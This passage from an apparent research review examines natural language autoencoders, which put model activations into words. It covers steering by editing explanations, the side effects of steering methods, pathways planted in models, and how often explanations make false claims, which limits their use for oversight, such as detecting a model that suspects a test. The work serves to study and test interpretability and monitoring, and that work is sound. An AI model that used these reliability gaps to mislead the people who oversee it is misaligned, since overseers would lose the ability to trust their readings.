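The small NLA worked much less well for reading larger models than for steering them. Vitenko mapped the larger model's activation into the small model's space, had the small verbalizer describe it, and mapped the reconstruction back. The FVE was 0.33 for the 8B model and 0.39 for the 30B one. The two maps alone, without any text, gave 0.58 and 0.69, so the text step lowered the FVE by 0.25 and 0.30.

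An explanation of the larger model should also reveal something specific to that model. Vitenko tested this at about 964 paragraph breaks per model, where the small and large models had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. If the explanations captured this difference, the larger model's explanation should have contained more doubt than the small model's wherever the larger model was more likely to start expressing doubt.

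The correlation was very weak, between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8B model and between 0.07 and 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how Vitenko scored doubt. Comparing the mapped activations along N, without any text, gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.17. The explanations mostly described the text that both models shared. Someone could use this NLA to steer a large model effectively but learn almost nothing about that model from it.

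Fine-tuning can also build the shorter style into a model's weights. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own shortest correct steered solutions. Without any vector, the model then used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 new MATH questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 points. Fine-tuning on its shortest correct unsteered solutions saved only 0.2%. Because the change from training on steered solutions is in the weights, there is no explanation to read or vector to remove.

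### Hard problems and useful checks

VERS lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Within MATH-500, the loss grew steadily with difficulty, from nothing at level 1 to 8.2 points at level 5. Halving the strength on the smallest model barely reduced the loss on competition problems, which was still 5.6 points. The other methods Vitenko ran on the competition problems also had lower accuracy than the unsteered model, although DEER's loss of 2.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B could be chance.

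Part of the explanation is probably that more of the model's checks are needed on hard problems, but the experiments don't separate this from other damage. With the edit at full strength, for instance, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

To find out which checks matter, Vitenko made the model give an answer before and after each of 43,539 passages of doubt in its solutions to MATH training questions. Only 1.8% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The answer was right both before and after in 41.4% of cases, and wrong both times in 55.6%. These labels are rough, since a check that changes nothing at the time may still prevent a later mistake.

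The activations contain some information about which checks will help. A probe that predicted at every paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start reached an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Vitenko tried two ways of making VERS more selective.

One variant built the direction only from doubts that had left a right answer unchanged. This direction was almost identical to one built only from useful doubts, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, and it lost about as much accuracy as N. Much of the similarity may come from inserting the same continue template in both cases.

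The other was to switch the steering off for four paragraph breaks whenever the probe predicted a useful check. This saved fewer tokens than switching it off at random equally often (20.1% against 29.5%) and was no more accurate. The problem is that only about 5 in 1,000 breaks come just before a useful check. At its threshold, the probe flags 100 of those 1,000 breaks and catches about 2 of the 5, so about 98 of its alarms are false. Each false alarm also lets the model run a series of idle checks.

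Ordinary VERS does not distinguish useful checks from useless ones. On the questions used for this test, it cut useful checks from 0.74 to 0.12 per answer and useless ones from 21 to 1.3. In Vitenko's own example, one of the doubts used to build N exposed the wrong area of 624, which suggests why losing useful checks is harmful.

### A doubt edit that added no doubt

Vitenko built a second direction, P, from the same 35 points and explanations, but used the doubt template instead of the continue template. If a sentence about continuing makes a model doubt less, a sentence about double-checking should make it doubt more. On 400 development questions, P made answers 3% to 15% longer without clearly changing the number of paragraphs containing doubt at any of three strengths.

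Reversing the sign of N, by contrast, made the model express much more doubt. At a strength of 0.25, −N raised the number of doubting paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2, with no clear change in accuracy. At full strength, it raised the number to 223, and more than half of the answers hit the token limit.

P and −N need not point the same way, because each depends on the text being replaced as well as the text being inserted. The 35 points all come just before a doubt, where the original explanation often already mentions checking or the word "Wait", so P often replaces one prediction of doubt with another, which changes mostly the wording. −N runs from the continue template back to the verbalizer's original predictions, so it contains the whole difference between continuing and doubting.

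The measurements fit this account. The doubt edit moved the reconstruction by an average of 200 units, compared with 288 for the continue edit, and its effects were less consistent from point to point. P and N have a cosine of 0.022, about what two random directions would have. In the single-edit test, the doubt edit worked only before ordinary paragraphs, where the original explanation seldom predicted doubt. A sensible next test would be to build P from those points instead.

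## Whether reading the state matters when text alone can steer

Any successful edit might have worked just as well if the original explanation had been wrong. The reconstructor turns any sentence into a vector, and that vector may work like an added instruction. So when someone changes "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and the couplet changes too, the edit may have replaced the model's plan to use "rabbit", or it may only have added an instruction to use "mouse".

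The formula for the edit direction, Δ = R(z′) − R(z), allows for steering from text alone. The activation h affects Δ only through the explanation z, so someone who had never run the verbalizer could type the same two texts and get the same vector. The only property of h that steering then uses is its length.

Some of the *VERS* results fit the rival account well. One direction, built from states in a single geometry solution, shortened thousands of other solutions whose states the verbalizer never described. In a smaller test, Vitenko built a direction from eight paragraph breaks in one grade-school solution and applied it at 14 points in competition problems. The share of continuations that opened with doubt fell from 88.4% to 6.2%. The inserted wording also affected the direction more than the choice of solution did, although averaging over many breaks would hide some differences between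 states.

If the rival account is right, edited explanations could still be useful for control, but the mouse edit would show only that the reconstructor can push Opus towards mice, not that Opus had planned a rabbit.

### Steering from a description alone

Several systems steer from text without any explanation of the current state. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the target model, without its later layers, to produce steering vectors. In the simplest version, the copy's only input is a steering prompt such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". A small extra network turns the copy's state at the last token into a vector, and the system adds this vector to the target model's activations at every token position.

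HyperSteer's design is close to the reconstructor's, but a reconstructor learns to match activations, while HyperSteer learns to produce vectors that make the target model write the desired responses. Its training set has about 16,000 steering prompts, and each tenfold increase in prompts raised performance by roughly the same amount. Matching activations may not be a handicap, though. In a small test with ten concepts, a text-only network that learned to copy existing steering vectors did about as well as one that learned from responses.

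Sun and colleagues also built two versions that receive more information. One gets the text of the user's prompt as well as the steering prompt. The other uses attention to read the target model's activations on the user's prompt.

A different approach, called FLAS, comes from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*. It takes a short description of a concept and moves the current activation towards it in several small steps:

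hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, T sets how far the activation travels in total, and tₖ is the time reached so far. The trained network v computes the direction of each step. Because v depends on the current activation, one description can produce different changes at different tokens, and the path can curve. If v always gave the same vector for a description, this would be ordinary steering with strength T. Jin and colleagues normally use three steps. With one step, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837.

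Both teams used AxBench, a benchmark of steering concepts described in English. A judge model gives each response 0 to 2 points for following the user's request, expressing the concept and being fluent, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. These are the results for concepts that were absent from training:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
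| HyperSteer, steering prompt only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, plus the text of the user's prompt | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, plus the target model's activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Text alone can steer a model, but HyperSteer did much better with access to the activations. Access to the text of the user's prompt, without any activations, gave a little under half of that improvement. Neither HyperSteer nor FLAS puts what it reads into words, so the scores are evidence that information about the current state helps steering, but not that an English explanation of it does.

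*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to editing an explanation because it uses one text to describe the current state and another to describe the desired one. Its network learns a path from random noise to real activations, given a description such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, UniSteer moves it part of the way back towards noise under the source description, then forward again under the target description. Moving it further back allows a larger change.

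UniSteer can choose a source description from a list of candidates, though it has no verbalizer to write one. It reconstructs the activation using each candidate and picks the one that gives the smallest error. With "toxic" and "non-toxic" as the candidates, this method classified 80% to 85% of texts correctly, depending on the model. NLA training also scores descriptions by reconstruction, but a verbalizer can write new descriptions and isn't limited to a list.

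Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It induced personality traits such as sycophancy more strongly than the four other activation methods they tried. Its average scores were 72 to 82, compared with 55 to 81 for the best alternative on each model. Combining many requirements was harder. When a prompt set ten constraints, UniSteer raised the satisfaction rate on the largest model only from 10.4% to 13.1%. The researchers did not test multi-step maths, planning or long conversations.

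*LatentQA*, the question-answering reader, steers by following a gradient towards the answer the user wants. The gradient depends on the current state, but nobody has to describe that state first. A change could alter the reader's answer without altering the target model's behaviour in the same way. The AxBench results above don't include this method, so they can't show how it compares.

### Side effects

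FLAS beats a written instruction on AxBench but loses that advantage on SteerScope, a wider set of tests from October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Besides relevance and fluency, it measures knowledge, maths, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

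Any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall, measured as an equally weighted average of eleven side effects. Some methods did better than prompting on individual measures. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, but stronger steering generally had larger side effects.

The results for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B show how much the methods' drawbacks can differ. The first three columns of numbers compare each method with the unsteered model on the judge's 0-to-2 scales. The last column gives the share of the improvement in the AxBench-style score that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

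| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |

FLAS expressed the concept slightly more than prompting did, but its responses lost six times as much relevance to the user's request. This is a serious problem for replacing prompts with vectors. Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering because users can adjust its strength, and can get stronger effects than prompting produces if they accept the loss of relevance.

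SteerScope doesn't include NLA edits, so their side effects could be better or worse than those of the methods it covers. HyperSteer changes every token position, and Sun and colleagues suggest that more selective interventions might do less unintended damage. That could favor an NLA edit made at only one line break.

The closest evidence for NLAs comes from *VERS*, which steers at many paragraph breaks. Vitenko had a judge model read 200 pairs of correct solutions, one steered and one unsteered, without being told which was which. The judge accepted 85.0% of the unsteered solutions and 83.5% of the steered ones as worked examples for a student. For the hardest problems, the figures were 75.0% and 67.5%, but there were only 40 such pairs. These results suggest that correct steered solutions remain readable, but they don't establish that steering leaves the model's other abilities intact.

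If an edit direction acts like an instruction, the obvious alternative is a written instruction, such as the plain request for concision in the VERS experiments.

### What the reward edit shows

The reward experiment is the best evidence that an edit changed something the explanation had correctly described. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus give odd numbers more often. Because the edit contained no number for Opus to repeat, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation had captured a latent belief.

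Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment shows a causal connection, in which the changed word selects a different region of activation space, the reconstructor produces a vector for that region, and Opus's answer depends on the result. They don't accept that this shows a belief rather than, say, a representation of the task instructions. Opus may also respond to the vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

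Comparing the vector to a prompt doesn't by itself rule out a change of belief, because a prompt can also change what a model represents about its situation. The comparison is a stronger objection to inferring that the original explanation was correct. A traveller who is told that the train is cancelled makes other plans whether or not they previously believed it was on time, so their reaction reveals very little about what they believed before.

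The original explanation's description of the reward has better evidence behind it. Without the line of code defining the reward, Opus always gave an odd number, so that line must have influenced its choice. This comparison doesn't require an NLA, and it supports the explanation's mention of a reward for even numbers. It does not show whether "belief" is the right word for how Opus represented the reward.

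Šekrst and Geld also propose using edits to check explanations. An investigator would change one claim in an explanation and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the investigator marks the claim unverified. If it does, the investigator steers with the difference and tests whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

This test is a useful filter, but their own objection applies to it. Suppose an explanation wrongly claims that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Editing the explanation to describe an aristocratic reader might make the model more deferential even if the model had never considered class, and the false claim would then pass the test.

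### Controls that would separate the accounts

The most direct control is to write both texts by hand and use only the reconstructor. If the difference between their reconstructions steers as well as an edited explanation, the steering did not need the verbalizer's reading of that state. Vitenko lists this test as future work in *VERS*, along with a version that omits the paragraphs the edits left unchanged.

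If hand-written texts failed, their style might be the reason, since reconstructors may handle unfamiliar prose poorly. A fairer test would use texts in the format of the warm-start summaries, which Claude wrote without access to any activation.

Another control is to edit claims that are known to be false. The explanation in the couplet experiment quotes a line about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. A researcher could change the jacket to a raincoat, add a steering vector of the same length as in the mouse edit, and count how many couplets mention raincoats. If editing false claims steers the model as well as editing true ones, successful steering isn't evidence that the edited claim was true.

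The mouse edit changed both the description of the planned rhyme and the explanation's errors about rabbits, such as the wrong final token, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from each change.

A researcher could also edit the explanation of an unrelated state. For the reward experiment, the researcher would take the explanation of an activation from another text, such as a recipe, insert a claim that even numbers are rewarded, change the claim to say they are penalized, and add the resulting direction to the activation in the original prompt. If this worked equally well, the rest of the explanation would hardly matter.

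The VERS experiments come close to this control because they reuse edits from one solution on many others. The steering still works, but all the states come from mathematical reasoning and all the edits happen at paragraph breaks. Swapping explanations between unrelated kinds of text would be a stricter test.

The most common control is a random vector of matched length. VERS includes it for both single edits and whole solutions, and the reward experiment also compares the edit with a random vector. These tests can't separate the two accounts, because an added instruction should also outperform a random vector.

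In VERS, the doubt edit made doubt more common only at points where the original explanation seldom predicted it. So the replaced text also matters, which counts against the simplest version of the rival account. But a hand-written sentence about ordinary progress might work just as well as the original text.

Reading the state with the verbalizer could also help an editor decide what to write, even if the finished vector works without it. Vitenko copied the doubt template from one of the verbalizer's explanations and based the continue template on what the verbalizer usually wrote before ordinary paragraphs.

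### Reaching the right answer by an unusual route

An edit might also succeed by pushing the target model into a state that ordinary text never produces. The later layers might then reach the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention changed the model's state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

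Measuring how far the changed activation was from natural ones didn't reliably identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. So a small edit doesn't guarantee that the model reaches its answer in the normal way.

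Liu and Chen's own test repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer mostly disappears, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. The test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges.

They then applied the test to the same four models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The rate was at most 0.2% for the intervention that adds the difference between two groups' average activations, which resembles steering with an edit direction.

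Liu and Chen got less reassuring results from a search trained to find directions that would switch the model's answer. They barred it from using the direction an earlier search had found and the main directions of variation in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this search's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range activity. This model has no planted pathway to switch off, so they can't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism.

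The test also misses cases where every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual. Of the successes known to depend on planted pathways of this kind, it flagged at most 2.6%. The low rates for standard interventions therefore rule out only the more easily detected form of the problem.

The NLA reconstructor has an advantage over HyperSteer and FLAS because it is trained to imitate natural activations and is not rewarded for changing an answer. HyperSteer and FLAS train directly on the target model's output, which might lead them to use any pathway that works. When Liu and Chen trained an unrestricted search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through those pathways. They did not test NLA edits.

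Amplifying an edit could remove the reconstructor's advantage. At a strength of 2, the VERS direction made the largest Qwen3 model hit the token limit in 39% of its attempts at competition problems. The mouse edit on Opus had no effect when patched in directly and worked only as an amplified direction.

Someone who only wants shorter answers may not care which pathway an edit works through, but someone using the edit to test an explanation should. A researcher could adapt Liu and Chen's test by collecting ordinary couplets that end in "mouse", recording the range of each later neuron's activation, and repeating the steered run with each neuron kept within its range. Liu and Chen's version checks only the final token of a prompt and doesn't cover pathways through attention. An edit at a line break affects the rhyme several tokens later through attention, so the adapted test would have to cover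 those later tokens and the attention pathways.

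## False claims in the explanations

Editing a false claim would be a useful control in steering experiments, but editors are also likely to edit false claims by accident, because most of the names and quotations in NLA explanations are wrong. Claims about the general theme are more often correct, at least in the one Claude pair where researchers measured them separately.

### Themes, names and quotations

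Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims in explanations from the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the verbalizer on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims that the text could confirm or refute. Haiku then judged whether each claim was right and whether it concerned a theme, an entity or a more specific detail. A theme claim might be that the text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. An entity claim might name Jungjong, a figure from that period, and a detail claim might give a supposed quotation. Haiku sorted some claims incorrectly, so the results are approximate.

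Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of the explanations' claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details.

The false claims were usually close to the subject of the text. One explanation included the false claim that a text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals. The text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. This error matters little to a reader who only wants to know the subject of the text, but it would waste the time of anyone looking for the source.

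Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the more often a claim recurred across the explanations of nearby tokens, the more likely it was to be true. They ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation had appeared in the previous nine explanations. This makes sense if neighbouring activations share most of their content, while guesses that fill gaps can vary from one explanation to the next. In their own audits, the researchers looked for themes and repeated claims in the explanations.

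They also tried to check claims with the reconstructor by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The claim-flipping audit of Qwen2.5-7B, where only 2.1% of changes made a clear difference, is a similar reason for caution.

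### Open models, before and after training

The four open pairs that Anthropic released do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the source text and the explanation. The judge split the explanation into claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the text as evidence for the first two labels. The share of contradicted or unsupported claims was 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma 3 12B, 76.3% for Gemma 3 27B and 76.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. These claims took up more than half of the explanations' tokens.

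An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, an explanation might correctly guess that a passage comes from a blog even if nothing in the passage confirms it. The percentages are therefore roughly an upper limit on the share of claims that are false.

But many of the errors are inventions. In one source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from a Qwen pair correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but the three names it includes, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. Ellzell ends in the same four letters as Grizzell, so the verbalizer may have picked up some of the spelling.

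A second judge received the explanations without the source texts. With the released pairs, it picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. An explanation can evidently be informative even when most of its claims lack support. The questions may partly explain this, since a wrong name from the right field often still indicates the topic.

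Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims did more damage in the Claude pair than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues reran the same recipe on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B), the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstruction improved.

The same training that made individual claims less reliable also made the explanations more informative about the particular text. Lek and colleagues paired texts that look alike but give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more likely a judge was to answer correctly when given the matching explanation instead of the other text's explanation. After the warm start, the judge was typically about two to three times as likely to answer correctly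 with the matching explanation. After a few hundred more training updates, it was three to eleven times as likely.

### Starting from false summaries

The warm start might be responsible for some of the false claims, because it trains the verbalizer on summaries from Claude, which could read the whole passage. To test how much the summaries matter, Zhang and Turner trained pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied only what Claude wrote. They used Anthropic's released code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control pair, with ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70.

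In the first experiment, the researchers added one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The Roman senator Cato supposedly ended his speeches this way. They chose it because it is very unlikely to be true of Qwen, whereas a sentence in favour of seafood might happen to be accurate. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the line. Joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

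The episode also shows that a claim can recur and still be false. Just after the warm start, the Carthage sentence would have appeared at each of the last ten tokens, and it was false every time. Checking for recurrence can help expose a random guess, but not a habit the verbalizer learned in training. A claim that also appears in explanations of unrelated texts should be trusted less.

In the next experiment, Claude wove admiration for Carthage into the descriptions themselves as metaphors, which should be harder to remove than a closing sentence. After 100 training steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with admiration, and one of those was about a graduate of Carthage College. The metaphors used up tokens that could have helped the reconstructor, so training favored explanations without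 them.

In the third, more worrying experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make its descriptions implausible throughout. Claude mostly did so, though it still quoted the last words of the passage correctly almost every time. Before joint training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 with these descriptions, compared with 0.61 with the ordinary summaries. Joint training closed nearly the whole gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively.

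The explanations did not become similarly truthful. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, with these results:

| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after joint training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Two pairs with nearly equal scores differed about tenfold in how often their claims were plausible. For a text about a form of exercise called Manual Resistance, the ordinary pair described marketing for exercise rehabilitation, which is partly right, while the other pair described a book. Both gave the correct final token.

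The ordinary pair's decline from 21% to 7.6% matters more in practice, because nobody would deliberately start from false summaries. This is another reason to read explanations from a verbalizer early in its training, even though its reconstructions are worse then. However, the experiments used only one small model, and the Opus 4.6 pair shows that a more truthful pair is possible, though its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either of these pairs.

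A quick follow-up dropped the summaries and trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, which it did very badly. After the warm start, the round trip had an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a control. Joint training raised it to 0.67, close to the control's final score, but the explanations read like imitations of the source rather than commentary on it.

In one source text, a web development company warned a public television network that another developer was scamming it. The output was about searching for a reliable web developer. It added someone called Crystal and stopped on "a", the last token of the source. Another source was a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies. The output was about friendship, in a suitably antique style, and ended by repeating "It will be better for", the phrase where the source also stops.

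These outputs are almost entirely false as quotations, yet they reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary explanations do. So the form of an explanation, including whether it sounds like a report on the model's thoughts, depends heavily on the warm start.

### Why the reward allows it

Because the reward depends only on the reconstruction, training removes useless statements more readily than false ones. The Carthage sentence was useless to the reconstructor, so it disappeared. But a false statement about a book on exercise may still help produce a roughly correct reconstruction, in which case training does little to remove it. Denamganaï also points out that the reconstructor never has to choose between a true account and a close but false one during training.

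Zhang and Turner suggest two compatible reasons why mostly false explanations could still score well. The few true parts might be enough, especially the final words, which Claude quoted correctly even in its implausible descriptions. Their pair warm-started on only the last paragraph of each summary nearly matched the control, which supports this. The false parts might also vary with the source text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

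The warm start may also teach the verbalizer to guess. Claude had the passage and could quote it, but the verbalizer has to produce the same quotation from one activation, which contains few of the specific facts. If it can't recover a name, the best way to imitate Claude's summary is still to write some name, and the KL penalty then discourages it from abandoning that style. Summaries that left out everything a single activation is unlikely to contain might reduce the guessing. The Carthage experiments don't test this, because they only added material to the summaries.

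Vague but true descriptions aren't an obvious solution either. "A notice from some university" may be more honest than "a notice from Berkeley", but if both reconstruct the activation equally well, they get the same reward. The reward doesn't account for the reader's preference between them.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. An ordinary reconstructor has to answer with one vector, even though an explanation usually fits many possible activations. If activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the smallest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve for an explanation z is

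2 − 2‖m(z)‖

where m(z) is the average of all the activations that would lead the verbalizer to write z. The reward therefore depends only on that average, and an explanation can narrow down the possibilities a great deal without earning anything for it.

The paper's example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. The true activation points right. The explanation "horizontal" is informative because it rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation.

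Flow-NLA rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation:

1. Mix the activation x with random noise ε to get a noisy copy, ax + bε, where a² + b² = 1.
2. Give the reconstructor the noisy copy, the noise level and the explanation, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Repeat this at many noise levels, from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation.
4. Add up the errors and reward the verbalizer for a small total.

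Written out, the reward is

r = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) is the noise level, which runs from −8 (mostly noise) to 8 (mostly signal).

In the example, suppose the noisy copy lands halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves towards right and the error falls. Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, the reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. "Horizontal" raises the reward by about log 2, as expected from halving the number of possibilities.

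Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLA on the same three open models as their reruns of the original method. The last column scores a judge's predictions, from the explanation alone, of whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification:

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Predicting the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
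| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 83.7% | 1.63 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original | 77.8% | 1.38 | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 81.3% | 1.50 | 73.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 69.6% |

Unsupported claims became more common during training under the original method. With Flow-NLA, their share stayed about the same as after the warm start, or fell. This doesn't seem to be just because the explanations became vaguer, since accuracy on questions about the source text was within about one point of the original method's. Predictions of the model's responses got worse for Qwen and Apertus but better for Gemma.

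Still, 61% to 73% of the claims lack support. The argument about averages concerns information rather than truth, so on its own it gives no reason to expect fewer false claims, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may favour unsupported wording. They also warn that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can credit to the reward. Rewarding agreement with the source text would be more direct, but they worry that it would bias explanations away from what the activation contains.

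Flow-NLA would need to be adapted for editing, because its reconstructor cleans up a noisy vector instead of turning text directly into a vector. One option is to give the reconstructor pure noise, so that the explanation is its only useful input. Its best estimate is then the average activation that fits the text. Subtracting the estimate for the original text from the estimate for the edited text would give an edit direction. But this method uses only the average, so it would discard the extra information that the new reward encourages. The published tests cover explanations and do not include steering.

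### Claims nobody can check

All these rates are for claims about the source text. People who use NLAs for oversight care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which they can't check against the text. If most of the checkable claims are false, that seems a good reason to distrust the rest.

*WorkspaceBench* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion. Its method, as Denamganaï describes it, tests whether NLAs and other readers can report an intermediate step in a model's processing. For instance, a model asked for the symbol of the element with atomic number 26 presumably works out "iron" before answering "Fe". The benchmark uses questions that Qwen3.6-27B gets right more than 80% of the time without writing out its reasoning. It excludes any question where the prompt or the answer names the intermediate step.

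The NLAs reported much of this hidden content, but the researchers found that nearly every explanation contained at least one claim that the surrounding text directly contradicted. They write that they put "low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims" if the checkable ones are largely false.

The hallucination measure counts a whole explanation as hallucinated if even one claim is wrong. If explanations each make ten independent claims, and each claim has an 80% chance of being right, about 89% of the explanations would contain an error even though most of their claims are true. The measure alone therefore can't show that most claims are false, though the rates from the open pairs suggest that they often are.

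Finding "iron" is also limited evidence of access to the model's processing, because a verbalizer that recovered the question from the activation could work out "iron" itself. The researchers picked many of the tasks because a person could infer the intermediate step from the prompt, and a language model given only the prompt was a strong baseline.

It's not clear how well an error rate for names transfers to claims about reasoning. The activation may hold little about a university mentioned several sentences ago but a lot about the word the model is about to write, so a claim about an upcoming rhyme could be more reliable than a claim about the text. It could also be less reliable, because the verbalizer has learned to describe what a model in that position would plausibly be thinking, and plausible thoughts are easy to invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their analysis to claims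 about the text and use other methods, such as attribution graphs, to test what explanations suggest about reasoning.

Readers that answer questions also make false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several from their verbalizers and asked one about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. It replied with an unrelated theory that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. They found these false claims harder to interpret than those in ordinary NLA explanations, because the reader can base a made-up answer on the question. An unprompted mention of deception is therefore somewhat better evidence than a "yes" to "Is the model being deceptive?", though it still needs checking.

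### Editing a sentence that was never true

Someone who edits a false sentence may get a different intervention from the one they intended. Recall the notice about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell, where the explanation named Berkeley. Suppose an editor wants the model to treat the notice as coming from Yale and changes "Berkeley" to "Yale". If the parts of an activation simply add up, which is an idealisation, the steered activation is

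(notice + Cornell) + (notice + Yale) − (notice + Berkeley) = notice + Cornell + Yale − Berkeley

The edit adds Yale and subtracts Berkeley, but the activation contained Cornell, not Berkeley, so Cornell stays in place. If the Yale and Berkeley parts of the edit direction are equally long and at right angles, half of its squared length comes from subtracting Berkeley. If the explanation had correctly named Cornell, the same edit would have replaced Cornell with Yale.

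Editing a false sentence can still have an effect. The reconstructor responds to whatever the text contains, so changing "Berkeley" to "Yale" may well make the model start writing about Yale. But the log of the intervention would show "Berkeley → Yale", and anyone who took it literally would conclude that the model had associated the notice with Berkeley.

The mouse edit on Opus partly involved a false claim. The explanation quoted the line "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick, rabbit", which isn't in the prompt, and the edit changed it to an equally fictitious line about cheese and a mouse. The carrot was one of the explanation's few correct details, and the edit made it wrong. The reward edit is easier to interpret because the system prompt did reward even numbers, and anyone could check the sentence before changing it.

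Editing only the most reliable claims may hardly change the vector. The explanations are right about themes more often than about names and quotations, but the reconstruction depends less on the themes.

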